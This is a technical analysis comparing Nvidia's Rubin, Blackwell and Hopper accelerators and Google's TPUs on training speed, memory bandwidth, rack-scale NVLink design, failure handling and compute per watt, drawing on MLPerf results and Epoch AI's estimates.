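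Rubin trained DeepSeek-V3 about twice as fast as the GB300 with 256 accelerators (31.96 ÷ 16.12). Nvidia also claims that Rubin is up to twice as fast per GPU, according to ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*. These results are fairly close to the ratio of the two chips' NVFP4 peaks, which is 2.3.

The GB300 was about 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 on DeepSeek-V3, and Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports gains of up to 1.6-fold in the June round, version 6.0. The two chips have the same bandwidth and the same speed in BF16 and FP8, so faster 4-bit arithmetic must explain some of the difference, along with faster exponentials and the larger memory, which lets developers store intermediate results instead of recalculating them. Different companies ran the two systems in the November comparison, so their software may also have contributed.

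The advantage of 4-bit arithmetic was less visible in very large systems. At 8,192 accelerators, the TPU7x took 11 percent longer than the GB300. This is almost exactly the gap expected from their 8-bit speeds, since the TPU7x's 8-bit peak is about a tenth lower, even though the GB300's 4-bit peak is three times its 8-bit peak. In a run of less than two minutes, however, communication between chips can hide differences in arithmetic speed.

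Large systems lose efficiency for the same reason. Rubin lost little, since four times as many accelerators made training 3.9 times as fast. But using 25 percent more GB300s, 10,240 instead of 8,192, made training only 11 percent faster. In November 2025, Nvidia submitted the first NVFP4 training results and reported that 5,120 Blackwells completed the Llama 3.1 405B training test in 10 minutes. By June 2026, Nvidia had cut this to 7.07 minutes with 8,192 GB200s, so 1.6 times as many accelerators were 1.4 times as fast. A real training run has much more work to divide, so it should lose less efficiency at this size. But it also loses time to failures and restarts, which a test of a few minutes can avoid.

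### What better software can and cannot change

Rubin's early results will probably improve. In June, Nvidia trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 accelerators. By November, 8,192 GB300s took 1.53 minutes, a 1.3-fold speedup. Nvidia's technical blog describes the June system as GB300, but its benchmark page lists it as GB200. If the benchmark page is correct, some of the speedup came from the newer chip. Hardwareluxx puts Nvidia's gains on unchanged hardware at 20 to 85 percent, depending on the model, and AMD's at about 20 percent. It attributes part of the progress to coding agents that now tune the low-level programs used in training.

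Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* advises developers to work out a chip's roofline and then measure a real model against it. If the model runs below the roofline, the software needs more work, such as dividing the model differently among chips or writing custom programs for particular steps.

Software can also raise a step's maximum speed by moving less data. A fused program can normalize the results of a multiplication while they are still on the chip, which avoids most of the 14 microseconds in the earlier example. Larger batches give each expert more tokens, so the chip loads the expert's weights less often for the same amount of work.

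Software cannot change the ratio between two chips' specifications. With equally good programs and short number formats throughout, steps limited by memory run 2.4 times as fast on Rubin as on the GB200, and steps limited by arithmetic run 3.5 times as fast. A run that mixes the two should have a speedup between those figures, as CoreWeave's did on DeepSeek-V3. In BF16, the range is 1.6 to 2.4 times.

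Nvidia's projection that Rubin can train a large model with a quarter as many accelerators is outside both ranges. To match it, Rubin would have to improve on CoreWeave's result by another factor of 1.5 while the GB200 stayed the same. That is possible, since the GB200's software has had longer to mature and the projection is for a far larger model than any in the benchmark. But Rubin would also need higher utilization than the GB200, and in the first results its utilization was probably lower.

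### Why reinforcement learning depends more on bandwidth

The ranges above apply to pretraining, in which a model learns from existing text and can process thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Writing the attempts can take much of the training time, and the model writes each attempt one token after another.

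To generate each new token, the chip has to read every weight it uses. In NVFP4, a weight takes up 0.56 bytes and is used in two operations per token, so generating a single text involves only 3.6 operations per byte read. The chip can generate many texts at once and use each weight it reads for all of them, but it needs about 510 texts to reach Rubin's break-even point. In the expert layers of the earlier example, where each expert handles one token in 32, it needs more than 16,000.

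Long texts add to the problem because the model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a cache, which the chip rereads for every new token. Texts written at the same time can share the weights, but each usually needs its own cache, so writing more of them at once means reading more data. Chu and colleagues make the same distinction for running finished models, where arithmetic limits how fast the chip reads a prompt and bandwidth limits how fast it writes the answer.

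A trillion-parameter model takes up about 0.5 TB in a 4-bit format. Tom's Hardware estimates that a GB300 rack could read the whole model at most about 1,150 times a second, and a Rubin rack, with 1,400 TB/s of memory bandwidth, about 2,800 times. Real systems fall far short of these rates, according to Tom's Hardware.

Suppose a developer's GB200s spend 60 percent of a training run generating attempts, at a speed set by memory, and 40 percent learning from them, at a speed set by arithmetic. Moving to Rubin makes the run 2.7 times as fast if the learning uses FP8 and 2.0 times as fast if it uses BF16. If arithmetic set the speed of the whole run, the figures would be 3.5 and 1.6. More reinforcement learning therefore narrows the gap in speedup between developers who have adopted short number formats such as FP8 and those who haven't.

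The November MLPerf round included a reinforcement-learning test on Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters. CoreWeave completed it in 22.78 minutes on 256 GB200s, and Google in 18.02 minutes on 640 TPUs. Google generated the model's attempts and trained on them at the same time, and says the chips assigned to training sat idle less than 3 percent of the time. But keeping those chips busy doesn't reduce the number of other chips needed to generate the attempts. Hardwareluxx reports that adding accelerators helped much less on this test than on DeepSeek-V3, for both Rubin and the GB300. It suspects limits in dividing the work or in communication, rather than the hardware alone.

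### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Peak FLOP/s is a poor guide to how quickly a chip can generate text, so Epoch AI introduced another measure, the Inference Performance Index, in November 2026. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison. According to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process, so the size and speed of memory matter much more than they do in pretraining.

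By this index, one GB300 is equivalent to eight H200s, although its peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. The index also counts the GB300's larger memory, 4-bit arithmetic and faster links.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to all AI chips sold. From the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, total capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold (90 percent range 4.2 to 5.1), while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips accounted for most of the difference, with about 73 percent of the inference capacity but only 50 percent of the peak compute.

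The index measures what the hardware could do and does not account for how mature the software is. When Epoch AI checked its model against Kimi K3, a large open model, the GB300 processed only about half as much as predicted. If newer chips fall further short of their potential than older ones, the 4.6 figure overstates the growth in usable capacity.

The figure is also of little use for judging pretraining, which depends more on arithmetic and doesn't usually involve such large caches. It may be the better guide for reinforcement learning with long tasks. More inference capacity could free accelerators for training, but only if demand for inference grows more slowly than capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* warned that a shortage was likely if current trends continued, above all for agents with long contexts.

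Epoch AI expects growth in inference capacity to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, already less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity. The eightfold gain from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large. In Epoch AI's model, Rubin has only about 2.2 times the inference capacity of the GB300, close to the 2.4-fold increase in bandwidth and well below the 3.5-fold increase in 8-bit speed.

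## Rack-scale systems such as NVL72

A large model runs on many accelerators at once, and each one regularly waits for data from memory and for results from other accelerators. Nvidia's NVL72 rack speeds up the exchange of results among 72 accelerators. The rack adds no peak FLOP/s, since 72 GB200 accelerators have a combined peak of 180 PFLOP/s in BF16 whether or not they share a rack. It increases the supply of training compute only by raising utilization, though it also makes larger models practical to train.

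### How NVLink connects 72 accelerators

Accelerators in the same scale-up domain exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast short-range connection. In an H100 server, the domain has eight accelerators. Data for another server goes through a network card and over a much slower InfiniBand or Ethernet network.

A GB200 rack uses 18 switch chips to extend the domain to 72 accelerators. Each accelerator has 18 NVLink connections, one to every switch chip, so its data can reach any other accelerator through a single switch. An accelerator can split a message across all 18 connections and send it at 900 GB/s. The switches can carry traffic from all 72 accelerators at that speed at once, so accelerators slow each other down only when several send to the same one.

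| Per accelerator, one direction | H100 | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in the domain | 8 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| NVLink (GB/s) | 450 | 900 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Network between domains (GB/s) | 50 | 50 | 100 | 225 |

The GB300 speeds come from *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and the software company Cursor. Nvidia publishes Rubin's speeds as totals for both directions, so the table halves them.

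### Ways to divide a model

Training Llama 3.1 405B in BF16 takes about 12.9 TB of memory, according to Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). That would fill the memory of more than 160 H100s, or nearly all the memory in a GB200 rack. Developers usually combine several ways of dividing the work among GPUs.

In tensor parallelism, each accelerator holds a slice of every weight matrix and calculates part of every multiplication. The accelerators have to combine their partial results within each layer before any of them can continue.

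Expert parallelism, which suits mixture-of-experts models, places a few of a layer's experts on each accelerator. After the model selects experts for a token, the accelerator processing that token sends its activations to the accelerators that hold those experts, then receives the results. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 expert layers, each with two such exchanges, so its forward pass involves 116 exchanges and its backward pass another 116.

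Pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive layers to each accelerator or group of accelerators, which passes its output to the next. This requires little communication, but the later groups are idle at the start of a batch and the earlier ones are idle at the end.

Data parallelism makes copies of the whole model and trains each on different text. The copies have to combine their gradients only once per weight update.

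Nvidia advises developers to keep tensor and expert parallelism inside the scale-up domain and to use pipeline parallelism to spread a model over more servers or racks. Data parallelism also works over the slower network outside that domain, because software can send most of the gradients while the chips are still calculating.

A larger domain makes this advice easier to follow. By Nvidia's accounting, the weights, gradients and optimizer data take 18 bytes per parameter, so one expert layer of DeepSeek-V3 needs about 200 GB. An H100 server has room for three such layers. Keeping each layer inside one server would take about 20 pipeline stages and leave many chips idle. A GB200 rack has enough memory for all 58 expert layers, before counting intermediate results. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need 180 TB, or 14 GB200 racks, but each layer could still stay inside one rack.

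### An expert layer inside and outside the rack

Suppose 64 accelerators share a layer with 256 experts, and each accelerator starts with 4,096 tokens. Each token is a list of 7,168 numbers and goes to eight experts. At two bytes per number, each accelerator sends about 460 MB, which takes at least 0.5 milliseconds over NVLink in a GB200 rack. If the 64 accelerators are H100s in eight servers, each sends about 410 MB over the network between servers, which takes at least 8 milliseconds.

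In Nvidia's measurements of an exchange this size, sending the tokens with its standard software took 0.9 milliseconds in the rack and 9.2 across the H100 servers. Newer software, which avoids sending the same token over the network several times, cut these times to 0.7 and 4.6. Returning the results took about as long again, so the full exchange took 1.4 milliseconds in the rack and 9.0 across the servers. Among only eight H100s in one server, the full exchange took 1.3 milliseconds, so the H100 is limited mainly by the size of its NVLink domain rather than the speed of its NVLink.

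The effect on utilization depends on how long the arithmetic takes. With experts the size of DeepSeek-V3's, including one that processes every token, each accelerator performs 3.2 trillion operations in the forward pass. The table assumes the multiplications run at half the peak FP8 rate. The GB200's network card is as fast as the H100's, so the H100 measurement gives a rough estimate for GB200s outside a rack. The Rubin column scales the rack measurement by NVLink speed.

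| One expert layer, forward pass | GB200, inside a rack | GB200, across the network | Rubin, inside a rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (ms) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Exchange (ms) | 1.4 | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| Total (ms) | 2.7 | 10.3 | 1.2 |
| Utilization of the FP8 peak | 24% | 6% | 15% |

These totals assume that the chips do no arithmetic during the exchange, which is too pessimistic. Software can split the tokens into batches and process one while sending another. On H100s, Nvidia used this method to cut the time chips spent waiting for exchanges from 30–40 percent of DeepSeek-V3's training time to less than 5 percent. But the method needs extra memory. DeepEP, DeepSeek's open-source program for sending the data, also occupied 20 of each chip's processing blocks, which made the matrix multiplications about 20 percent less efficient.

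### What racks have added to utilization

Nvidia's best results for DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 were 1,048 trillion useful operations a second per GB200 and 368 trillion per H100, making the GB200 2.8 times as fast. Its FP8 peak is 2.5 times as high, so the rack, the larger memory and all other differences together account for the remaining factor of 1.13. Utilization rose from 19 to 21 percent of the FP8 peak.

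The gain is small for so large a change in the network, partly because the H100 software already hid most of the exchange. The same exchange also takes up a larger share of the time on faster chips, so the GB200's utilization would probably have fallen without the rack. Nvidia found that once the rack had removed most of the communication delay, the accelerators were often waiting for the CPUs to issue their next instructions.

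*Nemotron 3 Ultra* contains a more direct test, because both setups used GB200s. During reinforcement learning, Nvidia's software at first assigned accelerators to expert groups regardless of which rack they were in. Keeping each group inside one rack made the whole system 20 percent faster.

Software written for small domains can waste much of the rack's advantage. Sul and colleagues compared several programs for expert layers on GB300 racks, and in nearly half of their tests a simple baseline beat the specialized ones. Their own program, written for the rack, sends tokens in batches of adjustable size and manages memory without waiting for the CPU. On 512 GB300s, it raised Cursor's training speed 1.4-fold, from 761 to 1,070 tokens a second per accelerator.

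Dense models benefit less from a larger NVLink domain. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports about 54 percent utilization in BF16 and 43 percent in FP8 for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s. Both figures hardly changed between 576 and 2,304 accelerators, although each domain had only eight accelerators.

The GB200 training results above are Nvidia's own. SemiAnalysis has measured both systems independently, but while running finished models rather than training them. Its *DeepSeek R1 GB200 vs H100* reports that when each user receives about 54 tokens a second, a GB200 in a rack handles 6,310 tokens a second and an H100 handles 554, an 11-fold difference. At 100 tokens a second per user, the difference is 32-fold. The GB200's FP8 speed and memory bandwidth are each only about 2.5 times the H100's, so most of the difference must come from the larger domain, the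 larger memory and better software. These results don't apply to pretraining, but they suggest that racks help much more with the text generation in reinforcement learning.

### The claim that Rubin needs one quarter of the GPUs

In January, Nvidia (2026) announced that training mixture-of-experts models on Rubin would take a quarter as many GPUs as on Blackwell. Its product page now gives the GB200 NVL72 as the baseline. The footnote to this projection gives the model's size (10 trillion parameters), training data (100 trillion tokens) and training time (one month), but not the number format or how many parameters the model uses for each token.

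If the model used 5 percent of its parameters for each token, training would take 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about eight times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. At the speed Nvidia measured on DeepSeek-V3, finishing in a month would take about 110,000 GB200s. If Nvidia's claim holds, about 28,000 Rubins would be enough, each running at 24 percent of its FP8 peak, compared with 21 percent for the GB200.

How much of the factor of four comes from the chip depends on the number format.

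| Format | Chip speed | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 on both, or NVFP4 on both | 3.5× | 1.14× |
| BF16 on both | 1.6× | 2.5× |
| FP8 on GB200, NVFP4 on Rubin | 7× | 0.57× |

The first row is the most plausible reading of the claim. On that reading, nearly all of the gain comes from faster arithmetic in low-precision formats, and utilization has to rise by 14 percent. The last row would make the claim easy to meet, but the comparison would be unfair because the GB200 can also train in NVFP4.

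That is about what Nvidia gained between the H100 and the GB200, when the domain grew from eight accelerators to 72. Rubin's domain still has 72, and its NVLink is only 1.67 times as fast as the GB200's. Sul and colleagues therefore expect communication to limit Rubin more than Blackwell. In the expert-layer example, Rubin is only 2.2 times as fast as the GB200, and its utilization falls. Sending tokens in FP8 instead of BF16 would reduce this problem.

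Other changes could raise utilization. Rubin's network between racks is 4.5 times as fast as the GB200's, which helps when a model fills many racks. Rubin also has 1.5 times the memory, so it could hold the 10-trillion-parameter model in nine racks instead of 14. A cluster with a quarter as many accelerators has fewer failures and less communication between copies of the model.

Nvidia has kept the claim but lowered some of the specifications behind it. In March, Tom's Hardware reported an NVLink speed of 3.6 TB/s per accelerator in both directions combined, and Nvidia now lists 3 TB/s. It has also lowered its memory bandwidth figure. CoreWeave's 2.7-fold gain on DeepSeek-V3 is the best measurement so far, and it would reduce the number of accelerators to 37 percent of the original number rather than 25 percent.

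Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running a Rubin costs $3.57 an hour, compared with $1.84 for a GB200. If Nvidia is right that training needs only a quarter as many Rubins, it would cost about half as much as on GB200s. With CoreWeave's gain, it would cost about 70 percent as much.

### Failures and spare accelerators

A training run usually stops when one accelerator or link fails, because the other accelerators need the data it produces or carries. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have its first failure within half an hour, even if each network link lasted five years on average. Dividing five years by 100,000 links gives 26 minutes.

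Operators can keep the training time lost to interruptions small. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, 78 percent of them due to hardware. With eight GPUs per server, that is about nine interruptions a day across the whole job, which still spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on useful training.

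In a large rack, one fault can put more accelerators out of use. A GB200 rack has 18 compute trays with four accelerators each. According to *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025), it is often simpler to take a whole tray out of service than to keep using its working accelerators. A fault in the NVLink wiring or a switch can affect the whole rack.

Operators can prepare for this by leaving some accelerators in each rack unused. Expert groups often have 64 accelerators, since 64 divides 256 experts evenly, which leaves eight of the rack's 72 accelerators, or two trays, as spares. Most of the accelerator counts in the MLPerf results, such as 256, 1,024 and 8,192, are multiples of 64 but not of 72, which suggests that companies often use racks this way.

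The eight spares account for 11 percent of the rack's peak speed. If they do no other work, they cancel nearly all of the 1.13-fold gain in utilization that Nvidia measured on DeepSeek-V3. The net loss compared with clusters of eight-accelerator servers is smaller, because those clusters need spares too. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity, based on two and a half years of failures on a university system with A100s and H100s.

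### Liquid cooling and slow first installations

The NVLink cables inside the rack are copper, which carries high-speed signals only a short distance, so the accelerators have to sit close together. A GB200 rack therefore gives off more than 100 kW of heat in a small space and needs liquid cooling. Chu and colleagues report that many data centers weren't ready for this, so Nvidia also sold a version that spread the 72 accelerators across two racks. In the GB200's compute trays, liquid removes 85 percent of the heat and fans remove the rest. Rubin's trays use only liquid, and Nvidia doesn't offer a two-rack version.

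The first GB200 racks were also hard to use. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on them, and that the leading laboratories still relied on H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs. The copper wiring was unreliable even after long testing, and operators lacked good tools for finding faults. Since a GB200 cost about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, it had to be at least 1.6 times as fast, after accounting for downtime, to be worth buying. Forecasters who count accelerators from the day they ship therefore overstate the training compute available in a new rack's first months.

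These problems were temporary. By September 2026, Cursor was using the program by Sul and colleagues to train its coding model on tens of thousands of GPUs. Nvidia has also removed the internal cables from Rubin's compute trays, because workers often damaged them during assembly. Jensen Huang says this cuts tray assembly time from two hours to five minutes. Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin production to ramp up much faster than Blackwell's, partly because Nvidia has learned from the earlier wiring faults. There are no public results yet on Rubin's reliability in long training runs. The largest Rubin system in the November MLPerf results had 1,024 accelerators and ran for about four minutes.

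## Power per accelerator and compute per watt

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 W and Rubin at up to 2,300 W. A data center with a fixed electricity supply can therefore run fewer Rubins than H100s, and its total compute depends on compute per watt.

### Rated power

Rated power, or thermal design power, is the level engineers use to size a chip's cooling and electrical supply. Nvidia notes that it is not a prediction of the chip's actual draw.

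The table's ratings for the H100, B200 and B300 come from Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million H100 equivalent AI GPUs*, and its Rubin ratings come from Chu and colleagues. Rubin has two columns because Nvidia offers two power settings on the same hardware, Max-P for the highest performance and Max-Q for the best performance per watt. Nvidia claims that the chip reaches the same peak clock speed at both settings, so both columns use the same peak compute. Compute per watt is in TFLOP/s (10^12 FLOP/s) per watt.

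| Per package | H100 | B200 (in GB200) | B300 | Rubin, Max-Q | Rubin, Max-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power (W) | 700 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,800 | 2,300 |
| Rated power per compute die (W) | 700 | 600 | 700 | 900 | 1,150 |
| BF16 per watt | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| FP8 per watt | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| FP4 per watt | none | 8.3 | 10.7 | 19.4 | 15.2 |

In BF16, Rubin is only 7 percent more efficient than the B200 at the Max-Q setting, and less efficient at Max-P. In FP8, it is 2.3 times as efficient at Max-Q and 1.8 times at Max-P.

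### Why power per package rises

Blackwell packages use more power than the H100 mainly because they have a second die. The B200's rated power per die is lower than the H100's.

Rubin has no more compute dies than Blackwell, but it has more processing blocks, a faster clock, and faster memory and links. The clock is especially costly. The power that a chip's logic uses for switching is roughly:

power ≈ capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

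Capacitance here measures how much electric charge the circuits move in each cycle at a given voltage. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. If voltage rises in proportion to clock speed, a 10 percent faster clock takes 33 percent more power.

The same relation makes it efficient to run chips a little below their top speed. In a comparison of Nvidia's accelerators, Sun lists the B200 at 1,000 W in ordinary eight-accelerator servers. That is 17 percent less power than in the GB200, but peak FP4 speed is only 10 percent lower. For Rubin, Chu and colleagues report that moving from the lower-power Max-Q setting to Max-P raises a rack's power by 20 percent and its performance by much less.

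Nvidia may also have raised Rubin's power rating because of competition. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* cites an unofficial report that Nvidia raised the rating from 1,800 to 2,300 W to stay well ahead of AMD's MI455X. The extra power would help Rubin hold high clock speeds under continuous load and run its memory and links faster. It could also improve yield, since Nvidia could sell chips that need a higher voltage to reach full speed.

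### Why compute per watt still improves

Smaller transistors and shorter wires have less capacitance, so each operation takes less energy. A designer can use that saving to lower the chip's power or to add circuits and run them faster. Nvidia mostly did the latter with Rubin, which has 1.6 times the B200's BF16 speed for 1.5 times the rated power at Max-Q.

Shorter number formats use less energy because they need smaller multiplication circuits. Nvidia doubled the tensor cores' work per cycle only in these formats, so Rubin's efficiency more than doubled in FP8 but hardly changed in BF16.

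Chips also use energy to move data, often more than they use for arithmetic. An NVFP4 number takes up 72 percent fewer bits than a BF16 number, so fetching it from memory or sending it to another accelerator takes less energy. Longer-distance links can also become more efficient. Chu and colleagues put the power draw of a standard 800-gigabit optical transceiver at 16 to 17 W. Building the optics into the switch package saves about 70 percent of that power, but only about 1 percent of a cluster's total, because the servers use far more than the network.

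Delivering electricity to the chip also wastes some of it. A Rubin board with two accelerators and a CPU draws about 4,800 W, compared with 3,000 W for the Blackwell equivalent. Nvidia now supplies the board at 50 volts instead of 12, so it needs 96 amps rather than 400. Wiring losses grow with the square of the current, so they are 17 times lower than at 12 volts.

### Power for the whole data center

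An accelerator's share of a data center's power includes CPUs, switches, the network between racks, power conversion and cooling.

| Power per accelerator (kW) | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator alone, rated | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8–2.3 |
| With its share of the rack | no standard rack | 1.7–1.9 | 2.5–3.2 |
| With its share of the site | 1.8–2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5–4.3 |

Chu and colleagues give 120 to 140 kW for a Blackwell rack and 180 to 220 kW for a Rubin rack, while Nvidia rates the Rubin rack at 227 kW at Max-P. The planned Kyber rack would draw 600 kW.

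The site figures vary more. For the H100, the higher figure comes from Nvidia. The lower figure follows from SemiAnalysis' *100,000 H100 Clusters*, which estimates that a cluster of that size uses 1.59 terawatt-hours a year, or an average of 1.8 kW per accelerator.

The top of the range for Rubin is 4.3 kW per accelerator, from *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* by the server maker Supermicro. It allows 5 MW for 1,152 Rubins. The 16 racks that hold them are rated at 3.6 MW in total, which leaves 1.4 MW for everything else. The bottom of the range is Nvidia's figure for a 100 MW site.

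### Nvidia's 100 MW site

Nvidia now publishes specifications for a whole 100 MW "AI factory" as well as for the chip and the rack. The site has 40,000 Rubins, so each gets 2.5 kW of site power. Their combined dense peak is 160,000 PFLOP/s in BF16 and 1.4 million PFLOP/s in NVFP4, or 1.6 and 14 TFLOP/s per watt.

At its 2025 conference, Nvidia (2025) compared two older 100 MW sites, one with 45,000 H100s and the other with 85,000 GB200 "GPU dies", or 42,500 packages. Multiplying these counts by each accelerator's dense peak gives totals that can be compared with Rubin's.

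| 100 MW site | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 45,000 | 42,500 | 40,000 |
| BF16 for the site (PFLOP/s) | 45,000 | 106,000 | 160,000 |
| BF16 per watt (TFLOP/s) | 0.45 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| FP8 per watt (TFLOP/s) | 0.89 | 2.1 | 7.0 |
| FP4 per watt (TFLOP/s) | none | 4.3 | 14 |

By these figures, Rubin delivers 3.6 times the H100's BF16 compute per watt and 7.9 times its FP8 compute per watt. With SemiAnalysis' lower power figure for the H100, the ratios are 2.9 and 6.4.

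The comparison also favors Rubin because, according to Nvidia's footnote, the Rubin site uses a power-management system called MaxLPS. The 2025 slide lists no similar system for the older chips.

### Power capping and MaxLPS

Operators normally reserve enough electricity for every rack to draw its maximum at once. Most racks draw less most of the time, so part of the supply goes unused. Operators can cap each accelerator's power below its rating and install more accelerators. According to Chu and colleagues, several cloud companies and AI laboratories already do this.

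MaxLPS, short for "Maximum Land Power Shell", adjusts the power caps continuously. Nvidia says the software reads the power use of GPUs and racks every few seconds, finds unused capacity, and sends new limits to the management chip in each server. Hardware handles spikes that last milliseconds. In an example from Nvidia, racks that share a 540 kW budget leave 170 kW unused, enough for another rack.

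More efficient cooling also leaves more of a site's power for computing. In Nvidia's example, a conventional 100 MW site uses 20 MW for cooling and other facility overhead. Rubin racks can take in water at 45°C, which outside air can often cool without chillers. For the MaxLPS site, Nvidia assumes a power usage effectiveness of 1.1, meaning the site draws 1.1 times as much power as its computing equipment. That reduces the overhead to 9 MW.

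Nvidia projects that MaxLPS will let up to 40 percent more Rubin accelerators run on the same power supply. In March, an Nvidia representative told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the gain from its power-management design was 30 percent. In Nvidia's inference tests, the power reserved for each Rubin rack fell from 136 to 101 kW with no loss of throughput, which makes room for 35 percent more racks. For GB200, the increase was 39 percent.

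The 40,000 Rubins in the reference site seem to include the full projected gain of 40 percent. At a power usage effectiveness of 1.1, 100 MW leaves 91 MW for equipment, enough for 400 racks at 227 kW each. Those racks hold 28,800 accelerators, and the gain raises that to about 40,000. If all 40,000 drew their full rated power at once, the racks alone would need 126 MW.

Nvidia nevertheless counts every accelerator at its full peak speed. Each chip may be able to reach that speed, but all of them together probably could not sustain it. Even at Max-Q, with racks at about 180 kW, the site's 556 racks would use the entire 100 MW and leave nothing for cooling or the network between racks.

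This matters more for training than for inference. In a large training run, accelerators work in step, so they tend to need full power at the same time and leave little spare power for the software to reallocate. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* reports that AI training typically uses over 80 percent of a data center's power capacity, compared with 50 to 60 percent for ordinary cloud computing. Nvidia says that a site used mainly for training may have to start with fewer racks.

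Power use during training swings sharply as thousands of chips calculate and then wait for data. Capacitors in the Rubin rack absorb part of each swing. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Nvidia measured a 13 percent drop in peak power during training. If peak power limits the number of racks, that drop makes room for at most 15 percent more racks.

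| Rubins in 100 MW | Accelerators | BF16 per watt | FP8 per watt | NVFP4 per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rating (227 kW per rack) | 28,800 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 10 |
| Max-Q (about 180 kW per rack) | 36,400 | 1.5 | 6.4 | 13 |
| MaxLPS | 40,000 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 14 |

The figures in the top two rows leave out the network between racks, so they are slightly too high. For a site that mainly trains models, the Max-Q row is probably a better guide than Nvidia's 40,000.

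Without MaxLPS, Rubin's advantage over the GB200 site shrinks from 1.5-fold to about 1.1-fold in BF16, and from 3.3-fold to 2.4-fold in FP8 and NVFP4. The smaller ratios also apply if both sites use MaxLPS and the GB200 site gains 39 percent more accelerators.

Measured training results fall between the BF16 and short-format figures. If both racks drew roughly their rated power, CoreWeave's 2.7-fold speedup on DeepSeek-V3 means Rubin did about 1.7 to 1.8 times as much training per watt as the GB200. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only about 1.2-fold.

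### Compared with the long-run trend

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that peak speed per watt of rated power grows 40 percent a year for leading accelerators. An older estimate, in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, is that efficiency doubles every three years, or grows about 26 percent a year. Over the roughly four years between the H100 and Rubin, efficiency would rise 3.8-fold at the first rate and 2.5-fold at the second.

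In BF16, Nvidia's chips have fallen well behind both trends. Rubin does 1.6 times as much BF16 work per rated watt as the H100 at Max-Q, and 1.2 times as much at Max-P. Its FP8 gain at Max-Q is 3.4-fold, close to the faster trend. Nvidia's projected gain in training per watt is smaller than the gain in peak FP8 performance. Its June 2026 data sheet projects that four Rubins at 1,800 W each will train large models in FP8 up to six times as fast as four Hopper chips (the H100's generation) at 700 W each, or up to 2.3 times as much training per watt of accelerator power.

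Compute per watt has improved faster for whole sites than for chips. In Nvidia's H100 site, the rest of the site uses 1.5 kW per 700 W accelerator. In the Rubin site, that overhead is only 0.7 kW if the accelerators run at 1,800 W. Better cooling and denser racks probably explain some of the drop, and the rest comes from MaxLPS and Nvidia's high power figure for the H100. Future generations can't repeat a saving this large, because removing all the remaining overhead would raise Rubin's BF16 compute per watt by only a factor of 1.4, equivalent to one year of improvement on Epoch AI's trend.

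Actual sites have kept to that trend so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every 7 months since 2024, while the record for power has doubled every 10 months. These rates imply that compute per watt grows about 1.4-fold a year.

Nvidia also advertises much larger gains for inference. *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* claims that the GB300 rack delivers up to 25 times Hopper's performance per watt when running DeepSeek V4 Pro. Much of this gain comes from the larger scale-up domain and from software, which improved results on DeepSeek V4 by up to five times in one month. Forecasts of training compute shouldn't use these inference figures.

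### Scarce chips or scarce power

If chips are scarce and electricity is not, operators can run every new accelerator and keep the old ones running. Compute per wafer then determines how much each generation adds to supply. Operators also have good reason to choose Max-P, because it gets the most work from each chip.

If electricity is scarce, operators must switch off older accelerators or reduce their power to run new ones. The new generation then adds only its own compute minus that of the chips it replaces. The table shows how much 10,000 Rubins add at 2.5 kW each, using Nvidia's site figures.

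| 10,000 Rubins (25 MW) | BF16 added (PFLOP/s) | FP8 added (PFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| With spare power | 40,000 | 175,000 |
| In place of 11,250 H100s | 29,000 | 153,000 |
| In place of 10,600 GB200s | 13,000 | 122,000 |
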